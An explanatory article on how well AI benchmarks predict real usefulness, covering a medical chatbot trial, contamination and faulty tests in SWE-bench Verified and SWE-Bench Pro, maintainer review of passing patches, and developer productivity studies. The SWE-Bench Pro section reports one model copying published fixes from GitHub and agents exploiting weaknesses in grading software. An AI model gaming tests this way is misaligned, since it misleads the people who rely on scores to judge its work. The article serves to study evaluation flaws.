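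Doctors take a similar exam, and researchers have directly tested whether a model that does well on it is useful to the public. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from looking after yourself to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

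The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, each based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants read a scenario as if the symptoms were their own, chose one of the five responses, and named the conditions they had considered. The list of conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each group produced 600 answers.

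When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time and chose the right response at most 44.2% of the time. The control group named a relevant condition more often, 47% of the time according to the technology news site The Decoder, and chose the right response about as often as the people using the models.

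The most striking result, the drop from 94.9% to 34.5%, probably exaggerates how much was lost. The scoring favoured long lists, because one match was enough and wrong guesses weren't penalised, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The question about what to do allowed a single answer, so it compares a model with its users more fairly. On that question the drop was about 12 points, and for Llama 3 it was small enough to be due to chance. The scoring doesn't distort the comparison with the control group, since all the participants answered under the same rules. That comparison shows that these chatbots were no better for the public than a web search, and in one respect worse.

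Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find where information was lost. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. When a model mentioned none, the user often hadn't told it enough. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

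More of the loss came afterwards, because participants named a relevant condition in only about half as many cases as the models did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions participants finally wrote down, 38.7% were right, so they would have done almost as well by picking from the models' suggestions at random.

An exam question skips both of these steps, since the examiner has already selected the facts that matter and a script collects the answer. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the first omission the "preformulation gap". Doctors normally close this gap by asking questions to take the patient's history, and a model's exam score gives very little evidence of whether it can do the same. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors reached the eventual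 diagnosis in 66 cases after only reading the referral letter and taking the history.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a standard benchmark could have predicted their results, a test of criterion validity that benchmark builders rarely carry out. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the human pass mark. But a model's score on the questions for a given scenario was largely unrelated to how well people using the model did on that scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the MedQA questions while its users scored below 20%.

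Replacing the participants with a language model that played the patient didn't solve the problem. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and how well they did on a scenario was unrelated to how well people did. They were also too consistent. Ten simulated patients with the same scenario and model nearly always gave ten right answers or ten wrong ones about what to do.

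The trial has limits. The participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have taken less care than a worried patient would. That could lower the scores in every group, but it doesn't explain why the control group did better. The scenarios described common conditions, which are easy to look up, and a chatbot might have a bigger advantage with rare ones. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, using models that are now far behind the best.

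### Newer models and different users

Some trials have found large benefits from using a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a model made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of the others were. The students had most of a medical education, so they were probably much better than the public at judging the model's suggestions. The two trials are compatible if the benefit of a model depends heavily on who uses it.

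Even qualified doctors can have trouble telling a model's good suggestions from its bad ones. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions with a model's help. The researchers didn't warn them that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The paper reports that the doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

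Other studies have tested newer models on messages like those a patient might send, but without real users. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged urgency correctly 64.1% of the time in an exam-style format and 68.2% when the messages imitated patients and the model could reply freely. With 170 responses in each format, the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that everyday wording alone made the model worse. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 was the best of three models at answering patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three made some major safety errors, including underestimating a case's urgency.

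Google has tested a chatbot on taking medical histories from patients, a step that exams leave out. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, though they corrected or added to as many as six. This is better evidence about history-taking than any exam score, because real patients decided what to mention. But the study took place at one hospital and had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot took better or worse histories than a nurse or a paper questionnaire would have.

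## SWE-bench: leaked solutions and faulty tests

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests models on bug reports and feature requests from users of real software, all of which programmers had already dealt with. A cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, became the standard measure of AI progress in programming. The tasks are much closer to programmers' paid work than bar exam questions are to lawyers'. But because programmers had already completed them, the solutions were on the internet, where models could learn them during training. The programmers had also written the tests to check their own fixes, so a different fix that worked just as well could fail.

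### From a bug report to a score

Django, a free toolkit for building websites, used to have a small bug in how it checked new usernames. Names were supposed to contain only letters, digits and a few symbols, but Django also accepted a name that ended in an invisible line break. Someone reported the bug, and a programmer fixed it by changing the end of two search patterns from `$` to `\Z`.

In SWE-bench, the model gets the text of the report and a copy of Django's code from just before the fix. It works as an agent, so it can open files, edit them and run commands over many steps. At the end it submits a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. A script applies the patch and runs tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is gone. For the username bug, such a test has to submit a name with a line break at the end and check that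 Django rejects it. Other tests pass both before and after a proper fix, and are there to catch patches that break something else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

*SWE-bench* (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that resolved a reported issue, installed without errors and came with at least one test that went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

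Many of the tasks were unfair. In one, a user had asked about an option called `copy` that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored. The hidden test required a warning worded exactly as the programmers had agreed in a discussion the model couldn't see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks to remove cases like this. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the report was and how likely the tests were to fail a valid solution. OpenAI dropped the task if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 on either scale, or noticed another major flaw. That removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 539. From these, OpenAI made a set of 500, keeping as many as it could of the tasks that would take a developer over an hour and picking the rest at random.

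GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the cleaned-up set, up from 16% of the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that impossible tasks had lowered scores on the original.

Brand and Denain (2025) examined the 500 tasks in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* Nearly half come from Django, and the reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, here the software that lets a model navigate and edit the code. DeepSeek R1 solved 33% of the tasks with Brand and Denain's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with different ones. Brand and Denain still thought a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects by itself.

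The username report described the bug and also suggested using `\Z`. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues found in 2024 that 32.67% of successful patches were for problems whose solution was already in the report or its comments, and they counted this as a leak. Brand and Denain reject this common complaint because real projects often ask users to suggest a fix. A suggestion does make the task easier, but the programmer who fixed the bug had it too. A model that learned the finished patch in training, however, has information that no programmer had when the report came in.

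### How leaked solutions raise a score

Suppose a model saw a share c of a benchmark's tasks, along with their solutions, during training. It succeeds on those tasks at a rate m and on unseen tasks at a rate p. Then

observed score = c·m + (1 − c)·p

Suppose the solutions to 30% of the tasks have leaked (c), and a model solves 95% of those tasks (m) and 60% of the rest (p). Its score is 28.5 + 42 = 70.5%. Someone who wants to use the model on similar but private code should expect it to solve 60%, so contamination has added c(m − p), or 10.5 points, to the score.

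The buyer sees only the 70.5%. If the model had seen half of the tasks and still solved 95% of those, the same score would mean p is 46%. But contamination adds nothing to the score if the model would have solved the leaked tasks anyway, because m and p are then equal.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to estimate these quantities for SWE-bench Verified. To establish that a project was in a model's training data, they asked the model to complete distinctive snippets of the project's code. Then they checked whether the fix for each bug was still in the code when the model's training data ended. For the best system in their data, this method marked 326 of the 500 tasks as seen. The system solved 264 of those (81.0%) and 130 of the other 174 (74.7%), or 394 in total (78.8%). If its success rate on the unseen tasks is what it would have scored without contamination, contamination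 added about four points.

Even that may be too much, because the unseen tasks tend to be harder. About 15% of them would take a developer more than an hour, compared with 6% of the seen ones. If the unseen tasks had the same mix of difficulty as the whole benchmark, the system's success rate on them would be about 77.6%, only a point below its score. Wu and colleagues emphasize that the top systems did much worse on unseen tasks that take one to four hours, but that comparison is between only 25 unseen tasks and 17 seen ones.

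The estimate may also be too low. Most of the fixes are older than the models' training data, and a task counts as unseen mainly if programmers have since rewritten the fix. A model could still have read the original version or the discussion about it, so some of the 130 successes may also come from memory. The trend is probably more reliable than the level. Wu and colleagues found that dropping the seen tasks cut the score by 42.5% for a system from 2023 but by only 5.2% for the one from 2025.

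### Looking for contamination

Brown and colleagues looked for contamination in GPT-3 by searching its training data for runs of 13 words that also appeared in a test question. They then removed the matching questions from each test to see whether the score changed. Outsiders can't do this, since companies rarely publish their training data. The search also misses reworded questions, as OpenAI's check on GPT-4 does. It would be of little use for SWE-bench, because the code of projects like Django is in nearly every large training set. The uncertainty is about how much a model gains from having seen that code.

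Testing models on new questions avoids the need to search their training data. GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and by 2024 the best models were solving more than 95% of its test questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and kept them private. It was difficult to make sure the new problems were no harder than the old ones. Writers aimed for the same number of steps, and the researchers discarded problems until the answers were about the same size. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems or 4.07 old ones. Two language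 models from before GSM8K's release also did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models more likely to generate the old questions tended to drop more, which suggests they had partly memorized those questions. But the leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop, and even Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination had inflated some of the scores but was not the main reason for them.

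Writing a matching set of bugs is much harder, because each one needs a large program around it. Researchers can collect newly reported bugs instead, but these may be harder to fix than the old ones. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.3% of 110 problems from after its release. Nobody knows how much of the difference is due to contamination.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) published both of those scores in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They also disguised the old tasks by rewording the reports, renaming files and functions, and reordering and rewriting parts of the code, without changing what the program did. The scores of three models fell by between 6.0 and 11.2 points. A fourth model, tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leaks, lost 14.4 points. Renaming hurt performance the most. On one Django task, an agent took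 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

The disguise might have lowered the model's score on the old tasks just by making the code harder to follow. To check this, Chen and colleagues also disguised the 110 new problems, and GPT-5.4-mini's score stayed at 17.3%. This is limited evidence, because the model solved only 19 of them. Losing about a quarter of those, as it did on the old tasks, would have meant four or five fewer solutions, a difference that chance could easily hide. It's also debatable whether the disguise removed only contamination. Knowing Django well isn't cheating, for a model or a programmer, though neither will have that advantage on a company's private code.

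Researchers can also question a model about a task directly. Chen and colleagues revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece, without the code, while experts watched for details that the model had not yet been told. Each model produced such details for more than 65% of the problems. Sometimes the detail was only the name of the right file, which a model can often guess. *Cross-Context Verification* cites a 2025 study in which models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for files from outside it. But for more than 18% of the problems, the models in Chen's study produced specific content from the patch or the tests, which would be much harder to guess.

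OpenAI automated this kind of questioning for OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which it published on 23 February. GPT-5 received each problem and its solution, and had 15 turns to get the details out of another model. A further model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three companies' models that OpenAI tested could recall some of the fixes:

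- Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the username report, and both changed lines, from the task's identification number alone.
- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change to an astronomy library and quoted the programmer's comment next to it word for word.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled the exact condition that another Django fix had added.

OpenAI published these examples but not the number of tasks that each model could recall. The examples show that c is above zero for all three models, but give little idea of its size. A model might also benefit from a solution that it can't recite. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a newer coding benchmark, instead compares models' successful patches with the original ones. On its own tasks, it found that the patches were too different to have been copied word for word. But a model could remember how a programmer fixed a bug and still write the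 patch differently.

### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI also investigated why progress had slowed. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and either the models or the benchmark might have been at fault for the remaining failures. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that o3, its reasoning model from 2025, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. The other seven had assorted faults.

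A task from pylint, a tool for checking Python code, has tests that are too strict about how the programmer writes the fix. Pylint can draw diagrams of a program, and a user wanted these to include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data to expect. The programmer who added the feature put part of the work into a new function and called it `get_annotation`. The test file begins by loading that function:

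```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The report never mentions `get_annotation`, so the task is unfair to anyone who doesn't guess that name. A model that drew the diagrams perfectly with a function called `read_type_hint` would still fail, because Python would look for `get_annotation`, not find it, and stop with an error before checking any diagrams.

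The tests for one Django task required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the report didn't explicitly ask for, but GPT-5.2 added it. Its written reasoning included the points that Django had perhaps introduced an `edit_only` parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2" (it was version 4.1) and that the code might be from before then. GPT-5.2 passed because it had memorized information from after the fix, which a programmer working from the report alone could not have known.

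These 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score (the benchmark's noise ceiling) would be 83.6%. The best score, 80.9%, would then mean solving about 404 of the 418 sound tasks, or 97%. But according to OpenAI, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that were almost impossible. If a model that scored 80.9% had passed 31 of the faulty tasks, it would have solved only about 89% of the sound ones. Either result looks impressive, but a rise in published scores could come from better programming or more memorization.

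The count of 82 is a minimum because OpenAI didn't check the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, and any tests that are too lenient are probably in that group. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, after reviewing 40 of the 85 that none of the top five systems had solved. Their employer, the research group Epoch AI, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Three developers reviewed each task in 2024 but missed many faults, some of which are hard to notice until a capable model writes a reasonable solution and the tests fail it.

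### SWE-Bench Pro, recommended and then retracted

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, built by the data company Scale AI. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent both leaks and unfair tests. They collected 1,865 tasks from 41 projects and published 731 of them. The public tasks come only from projects with "copyleft" licences, which generally require people who distribute software based on the code to share their own code. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. For 276 private tasks, they bought code from start-ups. They also rewrote each task's description, added a list of requirements and named any functions that the tests would look for, which should have prevented problems like `get_annotation`. The fixes were also larger, averaging 107 lines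 across four files.

Models did far worse on the private tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and 9.1% of the private ones, while GPT-5 solved 41.8% and 15.7%. Contamination could cause this gap, but so could harder code, and the two sets weren't matched the way GSM1k and GSM8K were. OpenAI's questioning method found some leaked solutions in SWE-Bench Pro, though fewer than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete patch word for word.

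In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, made five months earlier. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the rise may be due to better elicitation, since Deng and colleagues list a score of 43.6% for a model from September 2025. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions failed.

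A model can pass many of the broken tasks. One that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks, so even if it passed all 482 that the engineers didn't call broken, it must also have passed at least 105 that they did. Some of those had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this label more often than any other for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. So the model must have passed at least 36 tasks that were broken in other ways, whether by guessing what the tests required, remembering it or looking it up.

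The testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro in June because some models were copying solutions from the projects' recorded history. A later review by the benchmark's makers found that one leading model had copied published fixes from GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the reviewers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Agents also sometimes pass a task by exploiting a weakness in the grading software instead of solving the problem.

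Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish which tasks it had judged faulty in either audit, although it had released all of its reviewers' ratings in 2024. Without the new labels, nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to include such an audit trail, and a second score on any cleaner subset. Companies have begun to disclose that memorization may affect their scores, but they also advertise results on their own private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test without saying what was in it. Keeping a benchmark private protects it well against leaks, but also prevents outsiders from finding faulty tests like the one that demanded two spaces.

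### Errors in both directions

A test that requires a function name the task never mentions, such as `get_annotation`, lowers the score of a model that can do the work, while leaked solutions and tests that check too little raise the score of a model that can't. When a benchmark has all these faults, the errors partly cancel out, and readers can't tell from the score alone which error is larger. Exam-style benchmarks with wrong answer keys have a similar problem.

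The most detailed count of the faults, from October 2026, is in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026). Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. They sorted these 480 tasks by their main fault.

| Main fault | Tasks | Usual effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The grading set-up decides the result regardless of the patch | 247 | Lowers it |
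| The tests require something the instructions don't mention | 141 | Lowers it |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Lowers it |
| The tests check too little | 34 | Raises it |
| The instructions give away the solution | 22 | Raises it |
| Other | 21 | Unclear |

By this count, about seven times as many tasks had faults that lower scores as had faults that raise them. Some of these faults clearly affected scores. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any system tested before the repair, and all of the leading systems now solve 15. But a count of faulty tasks doesn't show how much each fault lowered scores. Many of the repairs to the grading set-up were precautions, such as running only the relevant tests instead of all of a project's tests. These precautions are also why the total of 480 is so much higher than OpenAI's estimate.

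The table doesn't account for solutions that models had memorized or looked up, which could have raised scores substantially. Dan and colleagues cite a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro that blocked access to leaked solutions. One model then failed 186 tasks that it had previously passed, and passed only 15 that it had previously failed. On 731 tasks, that would be a net loss of 23 percentage points. A model's original score could therefore have been much too high or much too low, depending on how often it had looked up the answer.

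On the 642 tasks that remain in the repaired version, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% without internet access. Six of the 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested score above 95%, so the benchmark is close to saturation for the best models, though it still separates them from weaker ones. Memorization is still possible, because all the fixes were public before the developers trained these models. But a model that is poor at new tasks of this kind could score as high as Opus 5 only if nearly every solution had leaked. If Opus 5 had seen half of the tasks and solved all of those, the contamination formula gives a success rate of 98.8% on the rest. Even if it had seen 90% of them, the rate on the others would be 94%.

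These are also much larger tasks than the username bug. A model that can complete nearly all of them can do a substantial part of what programmers are paid for, as long as someone has written down precisely what the software should do. In many jobs, programmers spend a good part of their time working that out. The score also counts any patch that passes the tests, even if the project's maintainers would reject it.

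## Whether code that passes SWE-bench is useful to developers

Even if a patch passes every hidden test, a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project's code, must agree to merge it before it becomes part of a real project. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, published in March 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what AI models can do, compared the benchmark's automatic grading with maintainers' opinions of the same patches. It concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass.

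### Asking the maintainers

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. By METR's counts for each model, 265 of these patches had passed the tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, only for a side check.

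The maintainers reviewed patches on GitHub much as they normally would, either accepting each one or asking for changes and giving a reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they could sometimes have guessed from the style. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which was generous to the models because contributors usually have to write tests for their own code.

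A low acceptance rate might only mean that the reviewers were strict. To check, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them and rejected about 15. On average, they thought the human patches were about 90% of the way to being ready, so most of the rejections were probably over minor details, on which maintainers differ.

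METR used the 68% to rescale the models' results:

rescaled acceptance = share of AI patches accepted / share of human patches accepted

The rescaled figure counts 68% as full marks, on the reasoning that these maintainers would have accepted 68% of the patches from a model exactly as good as the original programmers. If they accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its rescaled figure is 34/68, or 50%. Tasks on which the model failed the tests count as rejections.

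The rescaling is approximate because it relies on only 47 patches. The 68% has a standard error of almost seven points, so the true rate could easily be 55% or 81%, and the model with 34% would then be rescaled to 62% or 42%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

### What the maintainers rejected

On average, the five models' rescaled acceptance rates were 24.2 percentage points below their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the rescaling, the gap was 34.9 points. The gap appeared in all three projects but ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the project or the reviewer was unusually demanding.

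Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the software or didn't properly fix the reported problem. The last two faults are more worrying, because the tests were supposed to catch them.

The mix of faults differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where it had passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, patches whose only fault was poor code quality replaced many of the outright failures, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (61 patches against 63), but maintainers judged its code to be substantially worse, a difference that the test scores alone don't show.

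There is weaker evidence that usefulness is rising more slowly than scores. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR left out GPT-5, which was released without holding the benchmark record, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

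METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at such tasks half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. A model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the rate shortens the time horizon a lot. This is why the sixfold difference sounds far worse than the gap of 24 points. METR also had to extrapolate, since SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length.

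The gap was even wider in METR's *Research Update* (2025), a smaller comparison from the previous August. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the programmers' tests. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and METR estimated these would still need an average of 26 minutes' work. The original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task.

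One of those tasks was to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The tests can check whether the function returns the right text, but not whether its documentation is clear. All four patches that passed had too few tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. These tasks were much larger than SWE-bench's, averaging over 500 changed lines against 17, and the reviewers weren't maintainers and knew they were looking at AI code, so the 2026 figures are more reliable.

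### Valid patches that fail the tests

METR also checked for the opposite error, where the tests reject good patches. It reviewed 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would have merged. This seems to contradict OpenAI's audit, which found serious faults in more than half of the tasks it examined.

Most of the conflict comes from how each organization chose its tasks. OpenAI examined the tasks that its o3 model kept failing. A strong model may fail a task repeatedly because the task is hard or because the tests reject good answers, so this sample will contain far more faulty tests than a random one would. METR's patches were left over from a pilot and a later check. They weren't a random sample either, but METR hadn't picked them for being hard, and presumably most of them failed because they were wrong.

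OpenAI and METR also used different definitions. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution. METR counted only patches that a maintainer would have merged, so its figure would leave out a clumsy patch that fixed the bug but failed an unfair test. One in 27 is also too small a count to be precise, and is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

This matters for METR's main result, which assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about 30 of the 95 tasks. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of those patches, its rescaled acceptance rate would be about nine points higher, which would narrow the 24-point gap but not close it.

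### One attempt and no feedback

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer, while human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR thinks better prompts and tools could fix many of the quality problems. A developer could also send the patch back with a note about what to change. The study covers one benchmark and one set of agent tools, and the newest model it tested is more than a year old.

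Newer benchmarks are meant to include the maintainers' standards in the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one that Cognition, which sells a coding agent, built with the maintainers of 36 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each patch earns points on a weighted list of criteria but gets zero if it fails any criterion that counts as a "blocker".

Even a real merge is imperfect evidence that a patch is useful. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged patches in which coding agents had tried to make software run faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, but nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of the 28 cases with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't have shown the maintainer that the patch worked.

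### Whether AI saves developers time

A developer who uses AI can repair a flawed patch, so the practical question is whether getting the patch and repairing it takes less time than writing the code alone. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested this with a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, in large projects on which they had worked for five years on average. The equivalent of a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The outcome was the change in completion time:

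S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, so a task that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

Because the developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't appear more productive by splitting their work into smaller pieces or writing longer code. The measured time also included making changes that reviewers asked for, so passing some tests wasn't enough to finish a task. The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without help. METR later suggested that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising.

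The 19% is not a reliable estimate for programmers in general. These developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects had very high standards, and fewer than half of the participants had used Cursor before. The tools they used are also long out of date.

The follow-up that METR (2026) reported in February suggests a speedup but is hard to interpret. It began in August 2025 and involved 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, gives an overall speedup of 6% and a range of 5% to 25% depending on the context.

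The real benefit was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though this may also have been because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they might have been randomly assigned to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which are the tasks on which the measured benefit would have been largest. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

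Surveys avoid the recruitment problem but depend on people's impressions, which were badly wrong in the first trial. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When asked how much AI increased the value of their work, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Part of the difference may come from people using AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly need one.

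### More pull requests, but fewer extra releases

Companies can also count what their developers produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The average active developer was opening 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 a month by April 2026.

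AI may not have caused all of that rise. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. By their main estimate, AI use multiplied output by about 1.5. AI would account for the full 2.09-fold increase only if it also caused the part that everyone shared, for instance through automated reviewers.

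A target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, but the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which is good evidence that they didn't. It's weaker evidence that they did more real work, since AI can also write longer code than a task needs, as Becker and colleagues point out.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise, so there was no sudden collapse in quality. Reversals don't capture slower damage, though, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed also fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. A merge at this company in 2026 was therefore weaker evidence of quality than a year earlier.

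Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked developers' work through to published software. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Commits (small bundles of saved changes) rose by up to 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on rose by 50%, and releases (numbered versions for people to use) rose by 30%.

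Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is slightly unfair, because the 180% includes agents that work on their own. These agents can't release software directly, and Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from MIT's business school, that the researchers didn't calculate their effect on releases. The 30% matches the combined effect of the other two kinds of tools, autocomplete (10%) and agents that work alongside the developer (20%), since 1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32. Those tools raised commits by 140%, so most of the gain in commits still didn't carry through to releases.

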